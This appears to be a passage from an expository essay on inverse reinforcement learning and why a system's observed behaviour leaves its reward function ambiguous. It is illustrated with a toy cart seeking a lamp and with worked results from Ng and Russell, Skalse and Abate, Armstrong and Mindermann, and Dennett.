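The last result avoids the trade-off between belief and value by fixing the values in advance. Batra's observer is given every reward, so it does not have to infer whether the system values arriving in one cell three times as much as arriving in another. As Batra notes, ordinary data are also much more limited, and may include only one chosen action in each visited state, for a handful of tasks.

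## Which reward functions a policy leaves open

Batra's observer knows every reward and wants to learn how the system models the world. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the opposite problem. The observer knows what each action leads to and how heavily the system discounts the future, assumes the system knows this too, and looks for a reward function that makes the system's policy optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found that a large set of reward functions usually fits, a problem they called "degeneracy".

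To see how large the set can be, suppose the lamp stays in cell 5 and the observer already knows the cart's complete policy, so could learn nothing more from further runs. The cart moves right in cells 0 through 4, stays put in cell 5 and moves left in cell 6. Its discount factor is 0.9.

### The condition for a policy to be optimal

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. Suppose first that the reward depends only on the state. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows under the policy. If R lists the rewards, V the values and P_π the policy's transition probabilities, then

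V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R.

The policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to a more valuable state. The present reward drops out of this comparison, because the system collects it whatever it does next. For every action a, we therefore need P_πV ≥ P_aV, or

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

It is enough to check single departures from the policy. If no single departure ever pays, no series of them does either.

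For the cart, the condition means that values must never fall as it approaches cell 5. This gives six inequalities, including r₄ ≤ r₅, r₆ ≤ r₅ and r₃ ≤ 0.1r₄ + 0.9r₅, where r₃ is the reward in cell 3, and so on. A reward of 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere satisfies all six. Rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 0 in cells 0 to 6 also satisfy them, although they reward the cart in cells 1 to 4 as well. Even if the cart received 0.85 per step in cell 3, 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, moving on from cell 3 would still be optimal.

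If every reward is zero, both sides of the condition are zero, so the all-zero reward fits every policy in every environment. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no series of experiments can exclude it. An indifferent system may do anything, including exactly what a system with preferences would do, so a method that always recognized indifference would misjudge some systems that do have preferences.

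Amin and Singh class this as *representational* ambiguity, along with the choice of zero and unit. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, describe the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They call the ambiguity *experimental* when the present experiment can't distinguish between rewards that would produce different behavior in some other environment. The cart's six inequalities leave plenty of experimental ambiguity.

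### A bonus for moving right that changes nothing

The set of fitting rewards grows again if a reward can depend on the cart's movement as well as on its cell. *Potential shaping* starts with any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. It then adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

to the reward for each step. Over a whole run that starts in state s₀, the additions come to

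[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

because every later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum depends only on where the run starts, which the system can't change. Shaping therefore raises or lowers the totals of all policies by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

Suppose the cart originally gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends in cell 5, and let Φ be the cell number. Shaping then adds 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 to the reward for a step right from cell 2. It adds 0.6 for a step right from cell 3 and 0.5 from cell 4, and subtracts 0.5 for staying in cell 5. The table gives the totals for three ways of behaving from cell 2.

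| What the cart does | Total with the original reward | Total with the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to cell 5 and stays | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| Goes to cell 6 and stays | 0.81 | −1.19 |
| Stays in cell 2 | 0 | −2 |

Shaping lowers every total by 2, the potential of cell 2. Going to cell 5 is still best, and it beats going to cell 6 by 7.29 under both rewards, even though the shaped reward seems to encourage moving right.

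Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping preserves the optimal policy, and that no other kind of addition is guaranteed to do so unless we know more about the environment. Engineers had been adding bonuses to speed up learning, and some well-known failures came from bonuses that didn't have this form. For example, suppose the cart gets a bonus of 2 for every step that raises its cell number and no penalty for going back. The best policy from cell 5 is then to shuttle between cells 5 and 6 forever, which is worth about 15.3, while staying at the lamp is worth 10.

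### Means and ends

Under the original reward, the cart moves right only to reach cell 5, but under the shaped reward, moving right looks like an end in itself. Both rewards make the same policy optimal, so we can't tell from the policy which steps are means and which are ends.

An extreme case is to shape the original reward with Φ equal to each cell's value. Every correct move then earns 0, and every other move earns less. In cell 2, for instance, staying earns −0.81 and moving left earns about −1.54. A cart that looked only one step ahead and avoided negative rewards would behave exactly like a cart that planned its way to the lamp.

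*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an assistant program that sees someone choose vegetables over ice cream. The person may like vegetables, or may dislike them and eat them for their health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

A three-state model in the same paper shows that mistaking a means for an end can do serious damage. An agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. At each step, it has a 1 in 100 chance of moving to a middle state, where the reward is -1 per step. From there it can go on to a goal state, which gives a reward of 20 and sends it back to the ordinary state. If the agent always goes on, its average reward is about 0.19 per step.

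Suppose someone estimates the agent's reward and assigns the middle state 1 instead of −1, because good things follow from it. Under this estimate, staying in the middle state earns 1 per step, while going on earns about 0.21. A machine trained on the estimate will therefore stay in the middle state, where the true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. Shaping doesn't cause this problem, because it later subtracts the credit it adds. With a discount factor of 0.9, a system that stays in a state with a positive potential loses a tenth of that potential at every step.

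Standard methods of learning rewards from human judgments can learn a state's value instead of its reward. A common method shows people two short clips of behavior, asks which they prefer, and assumes that people judge each clip only by the total reward within it. But people also consider where a clip leaves the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this and the clips last a single step, the learned reward for each state can equal the state's value plus a constant.

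*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A program trained on a reward learned from human comparisons climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped there. Van Roy attributes this to confusion between reward and value. One remedy is to learn a reward function and a value function together, so that the value function can account for people's expectations.

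### A cart that sometimes errs

An optimal policy shows which action is best but not by how much. A partly random policy can be more informative if it makes worse mistakes less often. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) analyzes a system that gets a bonus for unpredictability on top of its reward. Its best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/λ), where Q is the action's reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and λ sets the amount of randomness. If a cart in cell 2 moves right with probability 0.8 and stays with probability 0.15, then Q is higher for moving right than for staying by λ × ln(0.8/0.15), or about 1.67λ.

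Writing f for the reward and V for a state's value, including the bonuses, the choice rule gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (average V of the next state).

The policy determines the first term on the right but leaves V unconstrained. Cao and colleagues prove that we can choose V freely for every state, and that each choice gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy. The noisy policy therefore determines the reward up to potential shaping, with −V as the potential. The cart has 7 × 3 = 21 unknown rewards but, as before, only 14 known numbers, which leaves one free choice for each of the seven cells.

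The simplest choice is to set V to zero everywhere, which makes the reward for each action λ times the logarithm of its probability. If λ is 1 and the cart moves right, stays and moves left from cell 2 with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the rewards are about −0.22, −1.90 and −3.00. Since every state has the same value, only the immediate rewards affect which action the cart takes. The description "it wants to do what it does" therefore satisfies the equations, much like the 1-and-0 objective that we can build for any system.

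*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses this solution, the log-policy, as a "pseudo-reward" to measure how much better one policy is than another under the system's own reward. This works because all the rewards that fit give the same difference, like the 7.29 in the table above. So the observer can learn how much the cart would lose by going to cell 6 without learning which reward it is optimizing. The comparison is valid only if the surroundings and discount factor stay the same.

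The log-policy does not help explain behavior, though, because an observer who adopts it as the reward has only copied the behavior. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that if the candidate rewards are the logarithms of a set of candidate policies, a leading method of inferring rewards is equivalent to fitting a policy directly to the data.

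The noise also has two explanations. The agent may value being unpredictable, or its reward for each action may include a random amount that changes at each step and that only the agent sees. Economists make the second assumption and call the model *dynamic discrete choice*. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, for a suitable distribution of the random amounts, both explanations give the same policy and the same distribution of runs. Observing the cart therefore can't show which explanation is correct.

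### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues catalogued which reward functions remain possible when an observer has unlimited data of various kinds. The table covers the main cases. A "fragment" is any part of a run. In a noisy comparison, a judge picks the better of two options more often when the difference between them is larger.

| Unlimited data | What remains open |
|---|---|
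| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly those actions best |
| A noisy policy of the kind above | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average |
| Runs that follow such a policy | The same, and any reward for steps that the runs can't reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the reward for impossible steps |
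| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with one potential for all starting states, and any reward for steps that no run can reach |
| Choices between lotteries over complete runs | The same, and the unit of reward |
| Comparisons of fragments without noise | The unit and the reward for impossible steps, and in some environments much more |

Noisy comparisons rule out more reward functions than perfect ones because the frequency of mistakes indicates how far apart two rewards are. Under the usual assumption about noise, if a judge picks the better of two fragments 73% of the time, that fragment's reward is higher by about one unit, whereas the choices of a judge who never errs show only which fragment is better. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

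Most of this ambiguity is harmless for someone who only wants to find the best policy in the same environment. All but one of the sources in the table give enough information to find it, at least in the states the system can reach. The exception is noiseless comparisons, because in some environments they determine little more than a ranking, and the best policy can depend on how far apart the rewards are.

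The ambiguity can become harmful when the surroundings change. If a locked door blocked cell 6, any reward there would fit the cart's runs, even a million per step. That reward would have no effect on the cart's behavior until someone opened the door.

Moving reward between the possible results of an action can also leave the policy unchanged. Suppose a patch of oil makes the cart slip and stay in cell 4 on one in ten attempts to move to cell 5. An attempt earns 0.9 on average under the original reward, and also under one that gives nothing for crossing the oil and 9 for slipping. Under either reward, the cart goes to cell 5 and stays there.

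If the patch then spreads until half of all attempts fail, an attempt earns 0.5 on average under the first reward but 4.5 under the second. A cart with the second reward would now repeatedly leave the lamp in order to slip. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a change affects the results of every action in every state, this kind of ambiguity can make any policy seem optimal in the new setting. The theorem requires rewards that depend on where a step ends, because rewards that depend only on the state and the action can't be shifted between a step's possible outcomes.

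### Two discount factors, or two environments

An observer can narrow the set of possible reward functions by combining data sources that leave different reward functions open. But Skalse and colleagues find that most of the popular sources leave similar ones open in a single environment, so data from several environments are more promising.

Changing the discount factor can reveal shaping, because the added rewards cancel only at the discount factor used to calculate them. Suppose we triple the potential in the corridor, so that Φ is three times the cell number. At a discount factor of 0.9, the cart still goes to cell 5 and stays there. If the discount factor falls to 0.5 but the rewards keep their old values, staying in cell 5 is worth −1 in total, while moving to cell 6 and staying there is worth −0.6. The cart would then go to cell 6, whereas with the original reward it would stay in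 cell 5.

Changing what the actions do can also help tell reward functions apart, if the reward is tied to the action itself. Suppose the cart gets the original shaped reward for pressing "right" in each cell, with Φ equal to the cell number, and an engineer swaps the wires so that "right" moves the cart left. Pressing "right" in cell 2 still gives a reward of 0.7. The best policy is now to keep pressing "right", which moves the cart to cell 0 and then pushes it against the wall for a reward of 0.9 per step. The return from cell 2 is 8.71, compared with about 0.41 for going to cell 5. With the original rewards for the same buttons, the cart would learn to press "left" and go to the lamp.

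The swap would reveal nothing if the extra reward were given for the movement, as in "0.7 for getting from cell 2 to cell 3". The additions would cancel as before, and both carts would go to cell 5. Before comparing two settings, an observer therefore has to decide what it means for them to share a reward.

Cao and colleagues give a general result for noisy policies with rewards that depend on the state and the action. If two policies come from the same reward function in settings with sufficiently different discount factors or transition probabilities, they determine the reward up to a constant. In the corridor, either a second discount factor or the swapped wires would be enough. If the two settings are very similar, though, small errors in the estimated probabilities could produce large errors in the inferred reward.

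Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can also identify it, sometimes from a single environment. For the noisy cart, there are then seven unknown rewards and 14 known numbers, which determine the reward apart from a constant. The assumption can also turn out to be false, since many policies fit no reward of this kind. Even when it holds, it isn't always enough to identify the reward. If the cart had to change cells at every step, it would alternate between odd and even cells, and we could add 0.9 to the reward in every even cell and subtract 1 in every odd one without affecting its behavior. The assumption also excludes any reward for moving right, so it can't be evidence that the cart has no such reward.

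Comparing environments can also show that the observer has described the states badly. Suppose a noisy cart seeks a lamp, and the observer records only which cell the cart is in and then moves the lamp. The cart's policy changes even though its actions have the same effects as before, so no single reward for cells and actions fits both policies. The observer would have to add the lamp's position to the state or conclude that the cart's reward had changed.

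### Environments chosen by the experimenter

An experimenter who can choose the environments can narrow down the reward function much further. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a person's unknown reward for each state is the same in every task, and that each task adds a known reward to it. Their method resembles binary search, in which each answer halves the remaining range.

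In the cart version of the experiment, the cart can either stay where it is forever or move to cell 0 for good, whichever other cell it starts in. We fix the reward in cell 0 at 0 and assume that the others lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the true reward in cell 5 is 0.3. The cart stays there when there is no fee, so the reward is at least 0. It leaves when we charge 0.5 per step, so the reward is at most 0.5. It stays when we charge 0.25, so the reward is at least 0.25. Each test halves the remaining range, and seven are enough to estimate the reward to within 0.01. We can run the search in every cell at once, so a longer corridor doesn't require more tests.

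The known payments fix the unit of reward, so only the choice of zero remains open. Amin and Singh had earlier reached nearly the same result by changing only what the actions lead to. Their method also needs few experiments, but it leaves both the unit and the zero open. When the experimenter must choose from a fixed list of environments, always picking the one expected to reveal the most is close to the best strategy.

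If someone else chooses the tasks, the observer may never find the reward, because the tasks might all be alike. In that case the observer has little need to know it, since copying the first demonstration would work every time. Amin and colleagues prove that a machine can limit the number of times it acts noticeably worse than the person would, even if an opponent picks the tasks. The limit grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

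All these guarantees assume that the system pursues the same reward in every task and chooses its actions as the method models them. If its errors follow an unknown pattern, the same behavior fits many more rewards.

### Picking one reward by convention

Most researchers can't redesign the environment, so they use a method to choose one reward function from those that fit the policy. Amin and Singh call the principles behind such choices "selection rules".

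*Maximum-margin* methods, which began with Ng and Russell, pick the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. For example, we could add up, over all cells, the difference in value between the cart's action and the next-best action. If the reward in each cell must be between 0 and 1, a reward of 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere gives the largest total. The method selects this reward, which is the one most people would expect, because it makes the alternatives look as bad as possible. However, the cart's behavior gives no evidence that they are that bad.

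*Maximum-entropy* methods find the most random behavior that matches certain features of the observed runs, and infer the reward from it. Cao and colleagues point out that a common version assumes that each action's probability is proportional to e raised to its reward. That amounts to giving every state the same value, so the method picks the log-policy reward. They say this version makes "the tacit assumption that the demonstrator agent is myopic".

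Bayesian methods start with a probability for each reward function and update it as data come in. If two rewards produce the same policy, they give every run the same probability, so no run can change the odds between them. An observer who starts out thinking the original reward is three times as likely as the shaped one will still think so after a million runs.

Economists often set the reward for one action to zero in every state, which can be sensible when the action is an outside option, such as not buying anything. Van der Laan and colleagues generalize this to fixing the average reward under any reference policy, and show how to calculate the single reward that results.

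Better statistics can't replace such a choice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that for rewards built from a fixed list of features, the squared error can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of runs. But their measure of error excludes differences between rewards that the data can't reveal. More runs therefore narrow down the class quickly but don't give a reason to prefer any reward within it.

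The convention of setting the reward for "stay" to zero can greatly affect the apparent goal. Applied to the original reward in the corridor, it gives the cart 10 for driving into cell 5, nothing for being there and −10 for driving out. The best policy is the same, but the goal now seems to be arriving at the lamp instead of staying there. Suppose the cart can now switch on a conveyor belt that carries it back to cell 4, without penalty, whenever it stays in cell 5. A cart rewarded for each step that ends in cell 5 would leave the belt off, but one rewarded for arriving would switch it on and collect 10 every second step.

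## When the system's errors are unknown

A cart that always stops one cell short of its target will stop in cell 5 when its target is cell 6. An observer who assumes that the cart chooses its actions well will infer a reward for cell 5 instead of cell 6. Knowing the cart's whole policy would not prevent this mistake, because the observer is wrong about how the cart turns a reward into actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use *planner* to mean the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the system's skill, shortcuts and mistakes. A planner p and a reward R are *compatible* with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward belongs to some compatible pair, because one possible planner returns π whatever reward it is given.

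The policy reveals little about the reward without assumptions about the planner. With the lamp fixed, the cart has seven cells and three actions, which allow 3⁷ = 2,187 deterministic policies. Suppose the only possible rewards are the seven that favor a single cell. A planner assigns a policy to each reward. One planner in 2,187 assigns the observed policy to the reward for cell 5, and the same fraction assigns it to the reward for cell 0. An observer who considers all planners equally likely therefore learns nothing about which cell the reward favors. Tests in other corridors don't help either, because a planner can assign policies in each corridor independently.

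Because of this ignorance, someone who wants to help the system may choose a policy far worse than the best one. Suppose that under some reward the best policy is worth 10 and the worst is worth −10. If the helper follows a policy worth 4, it falls 6 short of the best. Under the opposite reward, the same policy is worth −4 and falls 14 short. For any policy, the two shortfalls add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. Whatever the helper does, some compatible reward makes the shortfall at least half its maximum.

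### Three absurd pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit any policy. The table compares them with a sensible pair for the lamp-seeking cart. The last column shows how much the cart loses, measured by that row's reward.

| Planner | Reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the best route | 1 for each step that ends at the lamp | None |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the cart takes, 0 for any other | None |
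| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the cart takes, 0 for any other | 1 per step |
| Returns the cart's policy, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | None |

The second row pairs the 1-and-0 objective, which fits any system, with a planner that looks only one step ahead. That planner is optimal for this reward because the cart can always earn another 1 on the next step. In the third row, the objective ranks whatever the cart does as the worst option, and the planner always picks the worst option. In the last row, the objective gives every action the same score, and the planner produces the cart's behavior regardless of the objective.

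The reversal in the third row works on any pair. If we flip the sign of the reward and use a planner that flips it back before planning, the policy stays the same. The sensible pair therefore has a reversed version, in which the reward favors avoiding the lamp and the planner minimizes that reward. Moving the lamp to cell 0 distinguishes L from F, but it can't distinguish the sensible pair from its reversed version, because both send the cart to cell 0.

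### Why simplicity doesn't choose the sensible pair

It is tempting to dismiss these pairs as contrived and prefer the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. If we write K for this length in bits, the argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward. This takes one short instruction, so K(policy) ≤ K(pair) + c₁.
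2. Anyone who has the policy can turn it into the pair in the table's last row by adding "ignore the reward" and a reward of zero. So K(absurd pair) ≤ K(policy) + c₂.
3. Together, these give K(absurd pair) ≤ K(pair) + c₁ + c₂ for every compatible pair, including the shortest.

The other two absurd pairs obey the same kind of inequality. Reversing a pair changes its length by at most another constant, c₃.

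The constants depend on the programming language. In a rigged language, the symbol "0" could stand for the sensible pair, and every other pair could take millions of bits to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which these operations are short. This restriction seems fair, since in most languages a short loop can find the action with the highest reward.

But even small constants matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves a description's probability for each extra bit. Twenty extra bits make a description about a million times less likely. The inequality shows that the absurd pairs are close to the minimum length, but it doesn't show that the sensible pair is longer than they are. For the lamp-seeking cart, the sensible pair may well be the shortest.

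The argument therefore also needs the claim that a sensible pair for a human is much longer than the shortest description of the human's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this. They point out that a sensible pair must specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgments about what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so a sensible pair must contain choices that the policy doesn't determine.

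This is plausible but inconclusive. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behavior might work by representing what the person wants and how they reason, in which case the sensible pair would be about as short as the policy. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because it only replaces "highest" with "lowest" and adds a minus sign, and a language built around minimization might make it the shorter of the two. A helper who accepted it would keep the cart away from the lamp. So even if length can help decide whether the cart has a goal, it is a poor guide to whether the cart is seeking the lamp or failing to avoid it.

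Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time doesn't penalize the planner that ignores its reward, because it runs as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward's length allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's length allows the planner that looks one step ahead. Even if we required the planner and the reward to be about equally long, a planner could ignore the reward in even-numbered cells and follow a 1-and-0 reward in odd-numbered ones.

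### Assuming the system is nearly right

The usual reply is that a system is probably fairly good at achieving its goal. This assumption excludes the reversed pairs. Requiring the planner to do well for every reward it might be given also excludes the planner that ignores its reward. However, a perfect planner with a 1-and-0 reward still fits the policy, so at best the observer faces the same ambiguity as when the planner is known.

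*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) lets an observer choose how far from optimal each demonstrator may be. The observer watches several imperfect demonstrators that share a reward function and keeps only the reward functions under which each one stays within its limit. For example, suppose two carts with a discount factor of 0.9 get unknown rewards per step in cells 5 and 6 and nothing elsewhere. One cart stays in cell 5 and the other stays in cell 6. If the observer assumes that neither falls more than 1 short of the best possible total discounted reward, the rewards in the two cells can differ by at most 0.1.

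Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of possible rewards, but someone must first set a bound on how much reward each demonstrator loses. Suppose the true reward is 1 per step in cell 6 and 0 elsewhere. A cart that stops one cell short and stays in cell 5 loses 10, the largest loss possible. A bound loose enough to include the true reward would therefore exclude almost no other rewards.

### Learning the errors from known rewards

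An observer who knows a system's goal in some tasks can study its mistakes there and correct for them in other tasks. If the cart stops in cell 2 when its target is cell 3, the observer can infer that its target is cell 6 when it stops in cell 5.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea with simulated demonstrators moving around small grids. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or inconsistent over time. Each kind also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. One method trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used the network to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Another method had no known rewards and learned the planner and the rewards together, starting from a network trained to plan optimally.

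The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner earned when it used the inferred rewards, averaged over all twelve demonstrators.

| Treatment of the planner | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned together with the rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned together with the rewards, without that start | 2.6% |

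The method in the last row was nearly useless for finding rewards but good at predicting behavior. With optimal demonstrators, it predicted 72.4% of their actions in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal. It had found planners and rewards that together predicted actions well, even though the rewards were wrong. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

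The flexible network planned only approximately, so it did worse than an exact model of a rational planner when the demonstrators were optimal. The exact model recovered rewards worth 98.1% of the maximum, while the network trained on known rewards managed 86.9%. But when the demonstrators were noisy, the exact model got only 8.7%.

The method assumes that the system makes the same kind of errors in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different mental shortcuts for different tasks. The method also requires knowing some rewards in advance, and those can't be inferred from behavior.

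### Saying what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions that observation alone can't provide, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. For example, hardly anyone would explain the social security experiment by saying that people enjoy paying prices that match their social security numbers.

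For the cart with the jammed sensor, one such assumption might be that a reading is faulty if it stays the same when the lamp moves. The observer can then attribute L to the cart and count the trip to cell 5 as a mistake. Without that assumption, M and a perfect planner fit the cart's behavior just as well.

Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest using a system's internal workings to infer what it is optimizing. In their example, a poker player with a strong hand decides to call. She may want her opponent's money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect him to have the better hand. An observer could tell these goals apart by checking whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from his confident manner. But this requires assuming that the parts of her reasoning that seem to represent the cards really do.

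Such assumptions let an observer draw conclusions that behavior alone could never support, but they are only as reliable as the judgment behind them. When the assumptions are right, errors can even be informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a situation in which a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards are, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, showing the observer which one it is.

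### When the assumed planner is wrong

A wrong theory of someone's mistakes can be worse than no theory. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early, and still misses the deadline after several late nights because they underestimated the work. A machine that attributed the missed deadline to a preference for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they could write it again.

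Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which wrong assumptions are harmless. Assuming that the system is optimal is safe only if the system is exactly optimal. If the cart's policy isn't optimal for its real reward, any reward that makes the policy optimal has a different set of optimal policies from the real one.

It is safer to assume noisy rationality, in which the system is more likely to take better actions. An observer who is wrong about the amount of noise will still rank all policies correctly. If the observer needs only the best policy, it is enough that the system takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. However, the observer must have the right discount factor and the right probabilities for each action's outcomes.

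Even a tiny error in either can matter, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Suppose the cart's discount factor is 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.91. The observer might infer the usual reward of 1 for each step that ends at the lamp in cell 5, plus a shaping term:

200 × (0.91 × next cell − present cell).

At a discount factor of 0.91, the term cancels over a run, so this reward fits the cart's policy. At 0.9, the term adds the equivalent of twice the number of the cell where each step ends. Staying in cell 6 then earns the equivalent of 12 per step and staying at the lamp earns 11, so a cart maximizing the inferred reward goes past the lamp. With −200 in place of 200, it goes to cell 0.

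No sensible method would pick such a reward without a reason, and the theorem concerns what an observer can guarantee, not what usually happens. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might prevent some of these errors, as long as the true reward isn't excluded. They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the reward, but they note in their longer paper that the proof relies on rewards very close to zero. A cart whose reward slightly favors the lamp and one whose reward slightly disfavors it both move almost at random, so a little sampling error is enough to make one look like the other.

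### A changed goal or a flawed planner

The models above all use a constant discount factor, but people often seem to discount *hyperbolically*, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how quickly the weight falls. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home is worth 0. With k = 1, buying a membership and then exercising looks worthwhile at first:

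−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is immediate and the benefits are one step away:

−16 + 30/2 = −1.

Going home is now better, so the person leaves without exercising. On this reading, the reward never changed, and the planner was flawed because it didn't predict that it would later abandon its plan.

The behavior also fits a perfect planner with a constant discount factor of 0.9 and a goal that changes. With the original rewards, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so the person buys the membership. If their dislike of exercise then grows from 16 to 28, exercising is worth −28 + 27 = −1, and they go home. A friend might help the person stick to the plan under the first reading but leave them alone under the second.

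Even if we know the person discounts hyperbolically, one reward can produce three policies. A *resolute* person follows the original plan and exercises. A *naive* person buys the membership and goes home, as above. A *sophisticated* person foresees going home and never buys it. This problem doesn't arise with a constant discount factor, which is the only kind of discounting that never reverses a preference as time passes.

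Knowing which kind of person it is still doesn't determine the reward. The table gives two rewards for the gym example. Going home without buying a membership is worth 0 under both.

| | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy | Go home after buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Alternative reward | 14 | −46 | 30 | −30 |

Under both rewards, a naive person values buying over going home by 1 and, after buying, values going home over exercising by 1. Even a noisy version of this person would therefore behave identically under both. But a consistent planner with a discount factor of 0.9 would buy the membership and exercise under the original reward, and would go home immediately under the alternative, where buying and exercising is worth −3.1. So an observer who knows exactly how this person errs still can't tell what the person would do without the error.

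Skalse and Abate prove that in almost every environment where all runs end within a fixed number of steps, every reward has an alternative that produces the same behavior but has a different optimal policy. This result holds unless the weight on the next step's reward equals the consistent planner's discount factor.

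## The intentional stance and rival interpretations

An observer who can't learn a system's errors from its behavior can still assume that the system is roughly rational and check how well that assumption predicts what it does. Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behavior this method reliably predicts.

### Three stances

Dennett distinguishes three methods of prediction, called stances:

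- From the *physical stance*, an observer finds out a system's physical makeup and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. For the cart, that means the current in its motor and the friction on its wheels.
- From the *design stance*, an observer assumes that the system has a certain design and will behave accordingly. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the observer has to go back to physics.
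- From the *intentional stance*, an observer treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. The prediction is whatever a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

The observer begins by attributing to the system the beliefs and desires it ought to have. It ought to believe every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie or an optical illusion. People ought to want survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and stranger desires also need an explanation. The observer assumes perfect rationality at first and lowers the standard when the system falls short.

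Suppose a chess computer could take your knight, but would then lose a rook a few moves later. An observer who knows nothing about its program can predict that it will leave the knight alone, by assuming that it knows it would lose the rook and wants to keep it. This method often fails to single out one move, but it may reduce the legal moves to about half a dozen serious ones.

The procedure takes the system's purpose as an input, which is a problem for anyone trying to discover that purpose. An observer can use biology to infer what an animal ought to want, but has no similar guide for an unfamiliar cart. The observer has to try L as the purpose, then F, and keep the one that predicts better. Dennett allows for this by saying that a system has the beliefs that appear in its most predictive interpretation, and the same test can be used to attribute goals.

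### Lecterns, thermostats and vending machines

Someone could say that a lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and so does the lectern. Dennett rejects this description because we already knew the lectern wouldn't move and chose the belief and desire to fit. An objective that assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else fails for the same reason.

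A thermostat is a borderline case. An observer can correctly predict that it will turn on the boiler by saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants the room to be warmer, but little inside the thermostat ties that belief and desire to heat. With different connections, the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Similarly, the lamp-seeking cart would seek a heater with the same controller if someone replaced its light sensor with a heat sensor.

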